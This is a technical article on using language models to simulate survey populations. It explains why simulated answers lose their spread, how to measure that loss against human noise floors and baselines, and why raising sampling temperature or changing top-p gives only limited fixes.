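# Prompting and sampling fixes for flattened language-model simulations of populations

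## How simulated populations are made and how their spread collapses

Silicon sampling uses a language model in place of survey respondents. A researcher describes a person to the model in a few lines of text, asks the survey question, records the answer, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of described people. The pooled answers are used to estimate what a real population would have said. The method is appealing because it is faster and cheaper than surveying people, and in market research it is usually proposed as a pilot for a human study.

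The averages in simulated populations are often close to the real ones, but the spread often isn't. Simulated members of a group agree with one another too much, and simulated groups can differ from one another too much. Researchers have proposed several remedies that leave the model unchanged, such as sampling more randomly, describing each person more fully, or putting real survey answers in the prompt. Whether a remedy restores real differences between people or only adds noise depends on where the spread was lost.

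### The standard procedure

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They turned the recorded traits of real survey respondents into short backstories and had the model answer as each person. Later studies vary the details but mostly keep the same steps:

1. Draw personas from a census or an existing survey. Drawing whole records, instead of one trait at a time, preserves the way age, income, education and party go together in the population.
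2. Turn each record into a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to answer as. It might describe a married Hispanic woman of 46 with some college education, an income of $50,000 and no party.
3. Add the survey question and its answer options, send the text to the model, and record one answer. Each such request is a call.
4. Pool the answers and analyse them as if people had given them.

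A persona prompt together with the answers the model gives under it makes one simulated respondent.

The persona text does have an effect. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The same paper cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, some of them reporting distorted groups. Part of the disagreement may come from the choices that every simulation involves. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of presenting the answer scale. (Temperature is a setting that evens out or sharpens the model's probabilities.)

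A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. When the reply is a single digit from 1 to 5, one draw determines the answer. If the model gives the five digits probabilities of 10, 10, 25, 30 and 25 percent, a thousand calls with the same prompt will return the five answers in about those proportions. If it instead gives 99 percent to the digit 4, nearly every call will return 4.

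Silicon sampling therefore assumes that, for a given persona prompt, the model's probability for each answer matches the share of real people of that description who would give it. A prompt with six traits fits many thousands of people who disagree with one another. The prompt doesn't distinguish between them, so their disagreement can enter the simulation only through the random draw.

The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Most models that people now use through a chat window have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model follow instructions and give replies that people rate highly. Researchers used largely the same procedure on tuned models as on base models.

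### Flattening and stereotyping

Flattening means that answers within a simulated group vary less than those within the real group. Stereotyping means that group membership explains more of the variation in answers in the simulation than it does among real people. An invented example shows the difference. A town asks 100 renters and 100 homeowners whether it should allow more apartment buildings, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The table gives the renters' answers in the real town and in four possible simulations. The homeowners' answers mirror these, so as many homeowners answer 1 as renters answer 5.

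| Case | Renters answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average, renters and homeowners | Variance inside each group | Share of variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 10, 10, 25, 30, 25 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 1.55 | 14% |
| Flattened only | 0, 10, 60, 30, 0 | 3.2 and 2.8 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Stereotyped only | 6, 10, 12, 22, 50 | 4.0 and 2.0 | 1.56 | 39% |
| Averages right, spread too small | 0, 0, 50, 50, 0 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
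| Gap too wide, spread too small | 0, 0, 30, 70, 0 | 3.7 and 2.3 | 0.21 | 70% |

For two groups of equal size, the explained share is (gap/2)² divided by the sum of (gap/2)² and the variance inside the groups. Shrinking the spread inside the groups therefore raises the explained share unless the gap between them shrinks too, which is why the two faults tend to occur together. In the fourth row, the simulation gets both averages exactly right, but whether someone rents accounts for half of the variance in the answers, compared with a seventh in the real town. A researcher who checked only the averages would miss this difference.

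Persona prompts also narrow the spread because they contain little beyond group labels. If the model returns the most typical answer for each prompt, differences between people with the same labels disappear, while differences between groups remain. Geng, He and Trotta (2024) found this in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, where they used GPT-3.5 to simulate European Social Survey respondents from Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy, giving only sex, birth year and country. On a question about gay and lesbian rights, the simulated averages were mostly close to the real ones, but the variance was far too small. On whether governments should reduce income differences, the simulated women's answers showed almost no variance. The researchers attribute this to the model treating people who share the listed traits as the same person.

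### Evidence of the collapse

The best-known measurement of flattening comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender combined, to answer open questions on subjects such as immigration, health care or what life is like for someone of their identity. They then prompted four 2023 models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to answer the same questions from the perspective of one identity at a time, 100 times per identity and question. They compared the wording and meaning of the replies and sorted each reply into one of five categories.

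On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied replies than the people did. The two GPT models varied least, and their 100 replies tended to cover only about three of the five categories. Raising the temperature did not close the gap. The set-up is severe because each simulated group, such as 100 women, came from a single prompt naming one trait, whereas the real women had all lived different lives. A simulation built from full survey records starts with more variety.

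Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, started from full records and still found too little spread. They wrote persona prompts for 7,530 respondents of the American National Election Studies, a long-running US election survey, including each person's party and ideology. ChatGPT 3.5 then rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but simulated partisans looked more hostile to the other side and more alike than real ones. A common measure of polarization is the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own side and the other side. Among real partisans, this gap had grown by 7.8 points since 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. The simulated data implied growth of 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1.

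Errors of that kind can lead researchers to recruit too few people for human studies. A study to detect the growth in polarization with 80 percent power would need 129 partisans based on the human data, but only 16 based on the simulation. Bisbee and colleagues also found that 48 percent of the regression coefficients they estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from their human counterparts, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

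Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so their exact figures are out of date, but the problem remains. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, took questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and put 100 combinations of persona and question to GPT-4o, a tuned model from 2024, 50 times each. In 57 percent of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. This is a problem because each prompt listed only six traits and so described a great many people, who would not all have agreed. The same consistency would be reasonable in a simulation of one person, since a real person would mostly repeat the same answer.

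Jang and colleagues measured the error in the pooled answers with total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two answer distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. With 100 personas per question, the average TV between the simulated and real distributions was 0.46. Copying the personas' traits from the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48), so a poor choice of personas is unlikely to explain the gap.

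Newer and larger comparisons support this, though they concern general accuracy more than spread. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models against a large US election survey and found that they simulated subgroups poorly and were very sensitive to prompt wording. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 samples still diverge meaningfully from human ones in both modes tested.

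### Why the spread collapses

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the way developers train language models. Training uses a cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of the text that actually came next and rewards the likelier continuation. The model therefore produces common opinions over rare ones, and the variety within a group is lost. On this view, newer models trained in the same way will have the same problem.

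This seems too strong as an account of base models. Suppose that after a certain sentence the training text continues with "agree" 70 percent of the time and with "disagree" 30 percent. If the model gives "agree" the probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. A model that gave "agree" a probability of 1 would have infinite loss whenever the text continued with "disagree". So cross-entropy favours answers, including rare ones, in proportion to how common they are in the text. It cannot supply opinions that few people write down, or link an opinion to a group when, as Wang and colleagues themselves point out, online text rarely records who wrote it. The model learns how often a view appears in text, which may be quite different from how many people hold it.

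Instruction tuning is the more likely cause. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what pretraining and tuning penalise. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that occurs in the data, so the model spreads probability over all of it. Tuning by reinforcement learning penalises replies that score badly but does little to penalise leaving out good ones. A model can then do well by settling on one highly rated reply and dropping equally acceptable alternatives.

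Jang and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with their tuned versions. Their prompts stated a target distribution outright, for instance A with probability 70 percent and B with 30 percent, and asked for one outcome per call. After 200 calls they computed the TV between the outcomes and the target. A model that returned A every time would score 0.30 on this example. Averaged over five targets, tuning raised the error in all three model families:

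| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Llama model was an exception on the 70/30 target, where it did better than its base (0.02 against 0.15). Every base model failed the two uneven five-way targets, so tuning seems to have worsened a weakness that was already there.

The error grew with each stage of training in OLMo-2, a model family whose developers published every stage. The base model had an average TV of 0.236. This rose to 0.321 after fine-tuning on example replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Because each stage builds on the one before, these figures don't measure how much any single stage would increase the error on its own.

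A control suggests that additional training alone does not cause this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of tokens beyond the Qwen base model's training, but no instructions, and its error was 0.168, against 0.203 for the base. Jang and colleagues also took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned successor and added varying amounts of it back to the base. For Qwen, the error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that tuning itself increases the error, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, the targets were artificial, and matching a stated 70/30 split is a different task from answering as a person. The tuned models also had not lost the information, since they could still write out the correct shares when asked to describe them.

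Hu and colleagues provide the broader test on survey questions with SimBench, which gathers 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. It scores a model's predicted distribution of answers so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming all options are equally popular. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the options split evenly; on a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is roughly a 75–25 split. The reported correlation of −0.942 between disagreement and the effect of tuning comes from averages over bins of questions, so individual questions will follow the trend much less closely.

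Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities, but had the tuned models write out percentages for the options because this gave tuned models better results. The standard procedure of pooling one answer per call is a harsher test of a tuned model, and the losses may well begin at lower levels of disagreement there.

Among models above about 10 billion parameters, base models generally scored lower overall than their tuned versions. In the largest Qwen2.5 pair, the base model scored 13.3 and the tuned model 27.6. A statistical decomposition suggests this is because tuning added about 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and lost only 1.7 by narrowing the range of answers.

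## Measuring spread and separating it from noise

A fix can widen the spread of simulated answers by making simulated respondents differ more from one another, or by making each one less consistent from one call to the next. The pooled answers look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers need repeated calls for the same persona and question. They also need some idea of how much real people vary to judge the result. Researchers should run the following procedure, which provides both, before trying any fix and again afterwards.

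1. Find questions that real people from the target population have answered, on topics close to those of the planned simulation. Choose the fix on some of them and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Split the human respondents at random into two halves and compare the halves with each other. The difference between them is the human floor, the error that even a perfect simulation would show.
3. Put each persona and question to the model many times, in separate calls, and keep every answer.
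4. Compute each measure separately for every subgroup, for the real people, the simulation and a few baselines that use no language model.

A study should estimate the human distribution from as many people as possible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulates only about 100 respondents per question, but estimates the human distributions from the full surveys.

### Four measures

The formula for total variation distance is

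TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of real and simulated respondents who choose option k. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, describe it as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. In one of their examples, 34, 40 and 26 percent of Americans worry a lot, a little or not at all about paying bills. Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares are 12, 43 and 45 percent. Half the sum of the differences is 22 percent. To score a whole simulation, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, average TV over all questions and then over all groups.

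TV doesn't depend on the order of the options. If a fifth of real respondents strongly agree, TV is 0.2 whether the simulation moves them all to "agree" or to "strongly disagree". For ordered answers, it helps to also report the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how many answers have to move and how far.

The second measure is the ratio of standard deviations within a group:

SD ratio = SD of simulated answers in group g / SD of human answers in group g

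A ratio below 1 means the simulated group is flattened, and a ratio above 1 means it is too varied. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models distribute 1,000 hypothetical respondents over the answer options, the resulting groups were more dispersed than real ones, as measured by entropy. The same model can therefore look flattened or too varied depending on how a researcher prompts it.

The third is the share of variance explained by group:

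Group share = Σ_g w_g (m_g − m)² / total variance

Here w_g is the group's share of the population, m_g its average answer and m the overall average. If the simulated share exceeds the human share, the simulation stereotypes. Because a smaller spread alone can raise the explained share, *Answering the persona, not the person* multiplies it by the ratio of simulated to human variance, which puts the explained variance on the human scale. The correction can change a ranking. The traits in the persona explained 73 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 70 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so GPT-5-mini seemed slightly more bound to the persona. But its answers also varied less. On the human scale the figures were 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini. (For the real respondents the figure was 0.19, a gap that belongs to the discussion of richer personas.)

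The fourth measure is test-retest reliability:

Reliability = Var(person means) / [Var(person means) + mean within-person variance]

A person mean is one simulated respondent's average answer to a question over all repeats. Reliability is the expected correlation between two separate rounds of answers. It is 1 if each respondent gives the same answer every time, and 0 if respondents differ only by chance.

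With few repeats, the formula gives too high a value because each person's average still contains some noise. The remedy is to subtract the mean within-person variance, divided by the number of repeats, from the variance of the averages. Repeats are unnecessary when the model's token probabilities are available. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) computes each persona's mean and variance directly from the probabilities of the answer digits.

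### Splitting the variance into three parts

The measures overlap, and it is easier to see how if the total variance is split up:

Total variance = variance between groups + variance between persons within a group + variance within persons

The group share is the first part divided by the total, and reliability is the first two parts divided by the total. The standard deviation within a group is the square root of the sum of the last two parts, so the SD ratio cannot distinguish differences between people from inconsistency. A remedy for flattening is supposed to restore the middle part, the differences between people in the same group, but none of the four measures isolates it. The simplest solution is to compute reliability within each group, which removes the variance between groups from the formula.

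A single survey of real people gives only the sum of the last two parts. Separating them requires asking the same people twice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) does this for 2,057 people who answered 49 questions on two occasions. After removing differences between the questions' averages, about 61 percent of the variance was stable across the two occasions and 39 percent was not. Of the 61 percent, 6 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and 55 came from stable positions on particular questions. A simulation therefore should not aim for a reliability of 1, and making some personas generally more positive than others would recover very little of the real variation.

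The right target depends on the questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a pooled value of 0.78 from published human retests. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports an average human retest accuracy of 0.82 over 68 questions, and people were less consistent on some questions than on others. Such rates of agreement are on a different scale from reliability, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. Retests also include real changes of opinion, so, as Bang and colleagues point out, they give a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are.

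### A better score from coin flips

Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, that 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B would answer yes to a question, and that everyone would give the same answer if asked again. A model answers yes for every member of A and no for every member of B. TV is 0.30 in A and 0.40 in B, or 0.35 on average.

Suppose we now replace a random 60 percent of the model's answers with coin flips, with a new selection and new flips on every call. In group A, the 40 percent of answers we keep are all yes, and half of the 60 percent we replace come up yes, so 70 percent of all answers are yes. In group B, only the coin flips produce yes answers, so 30 percent are yes. The mean total variation distance (TV) falls to 0.05.

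With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, every simulated member of A now has an average of 0.7 and every member of B an average of 0.3. The variance of these averages is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance of each respondent's own answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reliability is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.21) = 0.16, down from 1. All of it comes from the difference between the groups. Within each group, reliability is 0 because members don't differ in any stable way.

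| Case | Yes in A and B | Mean TV | Variance between groups | Between persons in a group | Within persons | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70%, 40% | – | 0.023 | 0.225 | 0 | 1 |
| Original model | 100%, 0% | 0.35 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New coin flips on every call | 70%, 30% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.16 |
| Random draws from the real shares | 70%, 40% | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
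| Coin flips made once per respondent and kept | 70%, 30% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0 | 1 |

The coin flips improve the SD ratio and the group share as well as TV. The SD ratio rises from 0 in both groups to 1.00 in A and 0.94 in B, and the group share falls from 100 percent to 16 percent, close to the 9 percent among real people. Although all three measures make the fix look nearly complete, the simulated respondents don't hold stable opinions. If they answered again a month later, 42 percent of them would switch sides, whereas no real person would. Nor could a researcher find what distinguishes supporters from opponents within group A, because each simulated member is sometimes a supporter and sometimes an opponent.

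High reliability alone is just as easy to achieve. The original model scores 1 by giving everyone in a group the same answer. A model at temperature 0 also usually scores close to 1, because repeated calls return nearly the same text.

The case in the last row of the table is harder to detect. If each simulated respondent gets the coin flips once and keeps the result, the respondents differ stably and every measure so far looks good. But the differences are arbitrary, because a respondent's answer has no connection with anything else about them.

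When each simulated respondent corresponds to a real one, a researcher can test for this by predicting the real person's answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) treats the model's probabilities as forecasts and scores them with a proper scoring rule, which on average gives the best score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. One such rule is the squared difference between the forecast and the answer. The paper's baseline is the answer frequencies of other respondents, which require no information about the person. In group A, forecasting 0.7 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. The kept coin flips give 0.42 because they assign the wrong answer to 42 percent of people. If the added spread reflected who these people are, the error would fall below 0.21.

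Many simulations have no such one-to-one match. Researchers can instead compare the correlations between questions with those among real people, but noise distorts this comparison too. If the noise on two questions is independent, it multiplies their correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. Suppose opinions on taxes and climate correlate at 0.3 among real people and 0.6 in a simulation. Adding enough randomness to lower both reliabilities from 1 to 0.5 also lowers the simulated correlation to 0.3, matching the real one. Bang and colleagues therefore compare remedies at equal reliability, where the common remedies lose much of their apparent advantage.

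The amount of noise a model adds by itself varies. *Answering the persona, not the person* put 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variance among real people that the persona leaves unexplained. Asking that model again would therefore recover little of the missing spread, even if the variation between runs resembled real differences between people.

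### The human floor

Two random samples of real people usually give slightly different answers, even when they come from the same population. If the population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the total variation distance (TV) between two samples averages about 0.02 for samples of 1,000 people, 0.06 for samples of 100, and 0.13 for samples of 20. A simulated group with a TV of 0.13 from a real sample is therefore clearly wrong if both contain 1,000 people, but may be perfect if both contain 20.

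Chance may skew a single split, so it is better to average over many. Bang and colleagues draw 200 random half-samples of their test respondents and compare each with an equally large sample of other respondents. They score the simulations against the same half-samples, with one simulated respondent for each real one. Equal sizes matter because smaller samples are noisier.

Each measure needs its own noise floor, because two human samples differ more on some measures than on others. In the three US surveys that Bang and colleagues used, the ratio between two human samples averaged 1.00 to 1.04 for the within-party standard deviation (SD) and 1.01 to 1.20 for the share of variance explained by party. A simulation whose party share is 1.1 times the human value may therefore have no fault, but an SD ratio of 0.8 almost certainly indicates a fault.

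Results for small subgroups can be badly misleading if sampling noise isn't accounted for. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared simulated and real answers for every combination of up to three traits with at least 20 respondents in a Pew survey panel. Unusual combinations, such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists, at first appeared hardest to simulate, but they were also the smallest groups and had the noisiest human data. When the researchers subtracted the expected sampling noise, the pattern disappeared and even reversed slightly. Among groups of 100 or more, error was not clearly related to how unusual the combination was.

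Sampling noise also makes real groups look more different from one another than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) attributes about a fifth of the variance between societies' average answers to the sampling of respondents. The paper corrects for this by splitting each society's respondents into halves and taking the covariance between the two sets of averages. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance keeps only the real differences.

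The simulation has its own sampling noise. In the study by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini with the same prompts produced distributions that differed by a total variation distance of 0.119. An improvement smaller than this, for one group and question in a single run, may be due to chance.

### Baselines without a language model

Whether a TV of 0.3 is good depends on how easy the questions are. The simplest baseline is uniform guessing, which gives every option the same share. It had a mean TV of 0.363 on the questions that Meister and colleagues used. Predicting that everyone gives the most common real answer scored 0.71, which shows how heavily TV penalises a collapsed distribution even when it picks the right answer. GPT-4's token probabilities scored 0.550, which is worse than uniform guessing, even though uniform guessing uses no information about the question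 or the group. Meister and colleagues also drew 30 answers at random from each true distribution and got an error of 0.115, so no method that relies on 30 answers per group can be expected to do better.

A more demanding baseline draws each answer at random from the published answer shares for the respondent's group. In the coin-flip example, this baseline has a TV of 0 and a reliability of 0.09. Bang and colleagues ran a version using the shares for Democrats, independents and Republicans. On their main survey, its correlations between questions on different topics were about half as strong as among real people, and its reliability was 13 percent of the human level.

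A simulation that loses to this sampler on TV can still be useful, because the sampler uses human answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have. But a simulation that cannot beat it on reliability or on the correlations between questions adds nothing at the level of the individual respondent. Where complete survey records exist, a stricter test is to compare the simulation with a copula, a statistical model that reproduces both the shares for each question and the correlations between questions. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a copula fitted to human data did at least as well as the best language-model respondents.

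Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, show how much the choice of baseline can affect a conclusion. They simulated an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 in which people chose instant noodles under 12 different promotions, and used three baselines:

- The pooled human distribution, repeated for every promotion, tests whether the model responds to the promotions at all.
- A uniform distribution tests whether it has any information about people's choices.
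- A distribution with everyone at the human average tests whether matching the averages is enough.

For the number of packs bought, several models came reasonably close to the human averages. But the best model's distributions had a Wasserstein distance of 1.467 from the human ones, compared with 0.641 for the pooled distribution. Information about the promotion did not help the models enough to make up for their errors in spread. On the choice of brand, the best model easily beat all three baselines. Validating a model on one kind of question may therefore provide little evidence of its accuracy on another, even within the same survey.

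### Checks without human data

A researcher can compute TV, the SD ratio and the group share from published tables of each group's size and answer shares. These tables do not contain the correlations between questions or the reliability of people's answers, but a retest on similar questions can give a rough value for reliability.

Researchers can check whether a simulation contradicts itself without any human answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful various false or disputed claims were, as men, as women and as an average person. The average person's rating should lie between the other two. If men give a claim 2 out of 6 and women give it 4, an average of 5 is impossible. A stronger test requires one fixed mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim within a topic. Of 96 combinations of model,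 topic and prompt, only 12 passed the weaker test when it had to hold for 80 percent of claims, and 19 passed the stronger one.

Neumann and colleagues also checked whether groups differed where an expert would expect them to. Men and women should agree on the claim that a circle is round but differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations.

The logic of these tests for averages also applies to spread. The variance of a mixed population is at least the average of its groups' variances, weighted by size. If answers from "an average adult" vary less than those from men and less than those from women, something is wrong. Getting the same answer from every call using a broad description is also a bad sign.

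Repeated calls also work without human data. They should include rewordings and different question orders, because identical prompts may produce identical answers for superficial reasons. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives each persona a personality questionnaire five times in shuffled order, and measures the same traits again with two other sets of questions. It scores each persona by the median of the five rounds. This makes sense for describing a persona, but it hides the within-person noise, so a study of spread should keep the separate rounds.

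However, a model can give consistent answers that are inaccurate. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), repeated runs of a model on a security survey gave almost identical distributions that were far from the human ones. Internal checks also cannot establish whether stable differences between simulated respondents exist among real people. Differences assigned by coin flip would pass all of these checks if each respondent kept theirs. Neumann and colleagues therefore propose using their tests to reject bad simulations before paying for human validation, but simulations that pass still need that validation.

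## Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the temperature is usually the first remedy researchers try, because it means changing one number in the request and adds no calls. It makes unlikely answers more common by reweighting the probabilities the model already has. If the model's score for answer k is zₖ, the probability of drawing that answer is

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. For any two answers a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((zₐ − z_b) / T). A higher T brings this ratio closer to 1 and a lower T moves it further away, but the answer with the higher score stays ahead at every temperature. As T grows, all answers approach equal shares. As T approaches 0, the top answer takes everything.

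Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same answer without the scores. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 95, 4 and 1 percent, while real people split 40, 15 and 45 percent. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the square roots are 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 76, 16 and 8 percent.

| Temperature | Simulated shares (%) | TV from the human split |
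|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 95, 4, 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 76, 16, 8 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 52, 27, 21 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 40, 31, 28 | 0.17 |
| Uniform guessing | 33, 33, 33 | 0.18 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the error by a third, but the model still does worse than uniform guessing. It matches uniform guessing only when the temperature reaches almost 10, and its best result, at about 13, is hardly better. This is because the model ranks last the answer that most people chose, and no temperature can raise the probability of the last-ranked of three answers above a third. If a temperature sweep reports only a falling TV, the model may therefore just be slowly approaching uniform guessing.

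### When the gap between scores is too wide

The effect of a given temperature depends on the gap between the answers' scores. A gap of Δ between two answers produces a 70/30 split when the temperature T satisfies Δ / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats (the natural-logarithm unit for these scores) in GPT-4o on the task whose prompt states a 70/30 target. Producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. At T = 2, a gap of 14 would still produce the less likely answer only about once in 1,100 calls.

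Stating the target widened the gap, which was 6.50 without the instruction. On other targets the gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Even at 3.75, on a 50/30/20 target, the temperature must be above 7 to bring the top two answers into the right proportion. If the target splits evenly between two answers, no finite temperature works unless their scores are already equal.

These tasks are all artificial, and the gaps on survey questions may be smaller. The earlier finding that more than half of the persona-question combinations gave 50 identical answers out of 50 does not rule this out, because a top answer with a probability of 94 percent would still produce 50 identical answers about once in 20 tries. That probability corresponds to a gap of only 2.75 nats. Even that gap would need a temperature of 3.2 to produce a 70/30 split, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

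Models also differ a great deal. Given the same 70/30 instruction at T = 1, GPT-5.4 returned its favourite answer in 77 percent of calls, Llama-3.3-70B in 83 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all of them. A temperature of about 1.4 would bring GPT-5.4 down to 70 percent, but raising the temperature within the permitted range may have no visible effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Temperature and top-p on survey questions

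Jang and colleagues also tested temperature directly, on 13 questions from the Pew panel with 100 personas each. The average TV from the real answers fell only slightly as temperature rose, from 0.490 at T = 0.7 to 0.479 at 1.0, 0.471 at 1.3 and 0.463 at 1.5. Three separate runs of the baseline, with the same questions and settings, scored 0.479, 0.481 and 0.489, so most of the improvement from 1.0 to 1.5 could be variation between runs.

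On a set of 20 questions, they measured how much variety the higher temperature added to the repeated answers of a single persona. Going to 1.5 raised the entropy by 0.069 nats from a starting point of 0.145, where an even split over five options would be 1.61. TV fell by 0.015. (Prompt perturbation, changing the wording and option order between calls, added six times as much entropy on the same questions.)

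The second sweep varied top-p, a setting that often appears alongside temperature. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 1 excludes nothing. The average TV barely changed, at 0.490 for p = 0.5, 0.493 for 0.7, 0.482 for 0.9 and 0.489 for 1.0.

This is expected because top-p can only remove answers. In the example above, a top-p of 0.9 at T = 1 leaves only the first answer, which then has 100 percent of the probability. At T = 2, in software that applies the temperature first, it keeps the first two answers and removes the third, which most people chose. Top-k and min-p have the same limitation. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p keeps tokens with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. A researcher who raises the temperature but leaves a default top-p or top-k on may see little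 change for that reason alone. The proper use of these settings is to cut off nonsense at high temperatures, which matters most when the model writes at length.

### Why long answers fall apart

The best-known test of temperature on written answers is now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to speak as Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and collected 100 free-text replies at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. They stopped at 1.4 because the replies had turned into nonsense. Only one of their four measures of variety passed the human level, and only at 1.4. It counted unusual words and word pairs, so gibberish scored well on it. The replies still varied less than the human ones on the two measures of meaning and on the number of answer categories covered.

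The arithmetic of long vocabularies explains why the text fails so suddenly. Imagine that at some point in a sentence one token is right, and 100,000 others, all of them nonsensical there, share a probability of 0.01 percent between them. Each has a probability of one in a billion. Raising the temperature multiplies these tiny probabilities far more than it reduces the large one:

| Temperature | Chance of a nonsensical token | Expected number in 100 tokens |
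|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| 2.0 | 76% | 76 |

The model also continues from each stray token it samples, so errors lead to more errors. A single-digit answer leaves only one chance to sample a stray token, and the researcher can discard invalid answers or restrict sampling to valid digits. Researchers can therefore use higher temperatures for closed questions than for open ones.

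### A case where higher temperatures helped

The most favourable evidence comes from operations management, the study of how people run inventories, auctions, queues and supply chains. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published laboratory experiments with language models in place of the participants. The models often reproduced the effect each experiment was designed to show, but their decisions bunched on a few values. In one experiment, participants decided how much of a high-profit product to stock before knowing demand. Human orders covered a wide range, while even the strongest models repeatedly chose the same few quantities.

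Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen-32B at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, each with 16 settings of top-p, min-p and top-k. Higher temperatures generally brought the simulated decisions closer to the human ones in Wasserstein distance. They report that tuning all the settings together reduced this distance by 12 to 76 percent from the defaults, depending on the experiment. In most of the nine experiments, the tuned model matched the larger Qwen-72B or GPT-4 at default settings.

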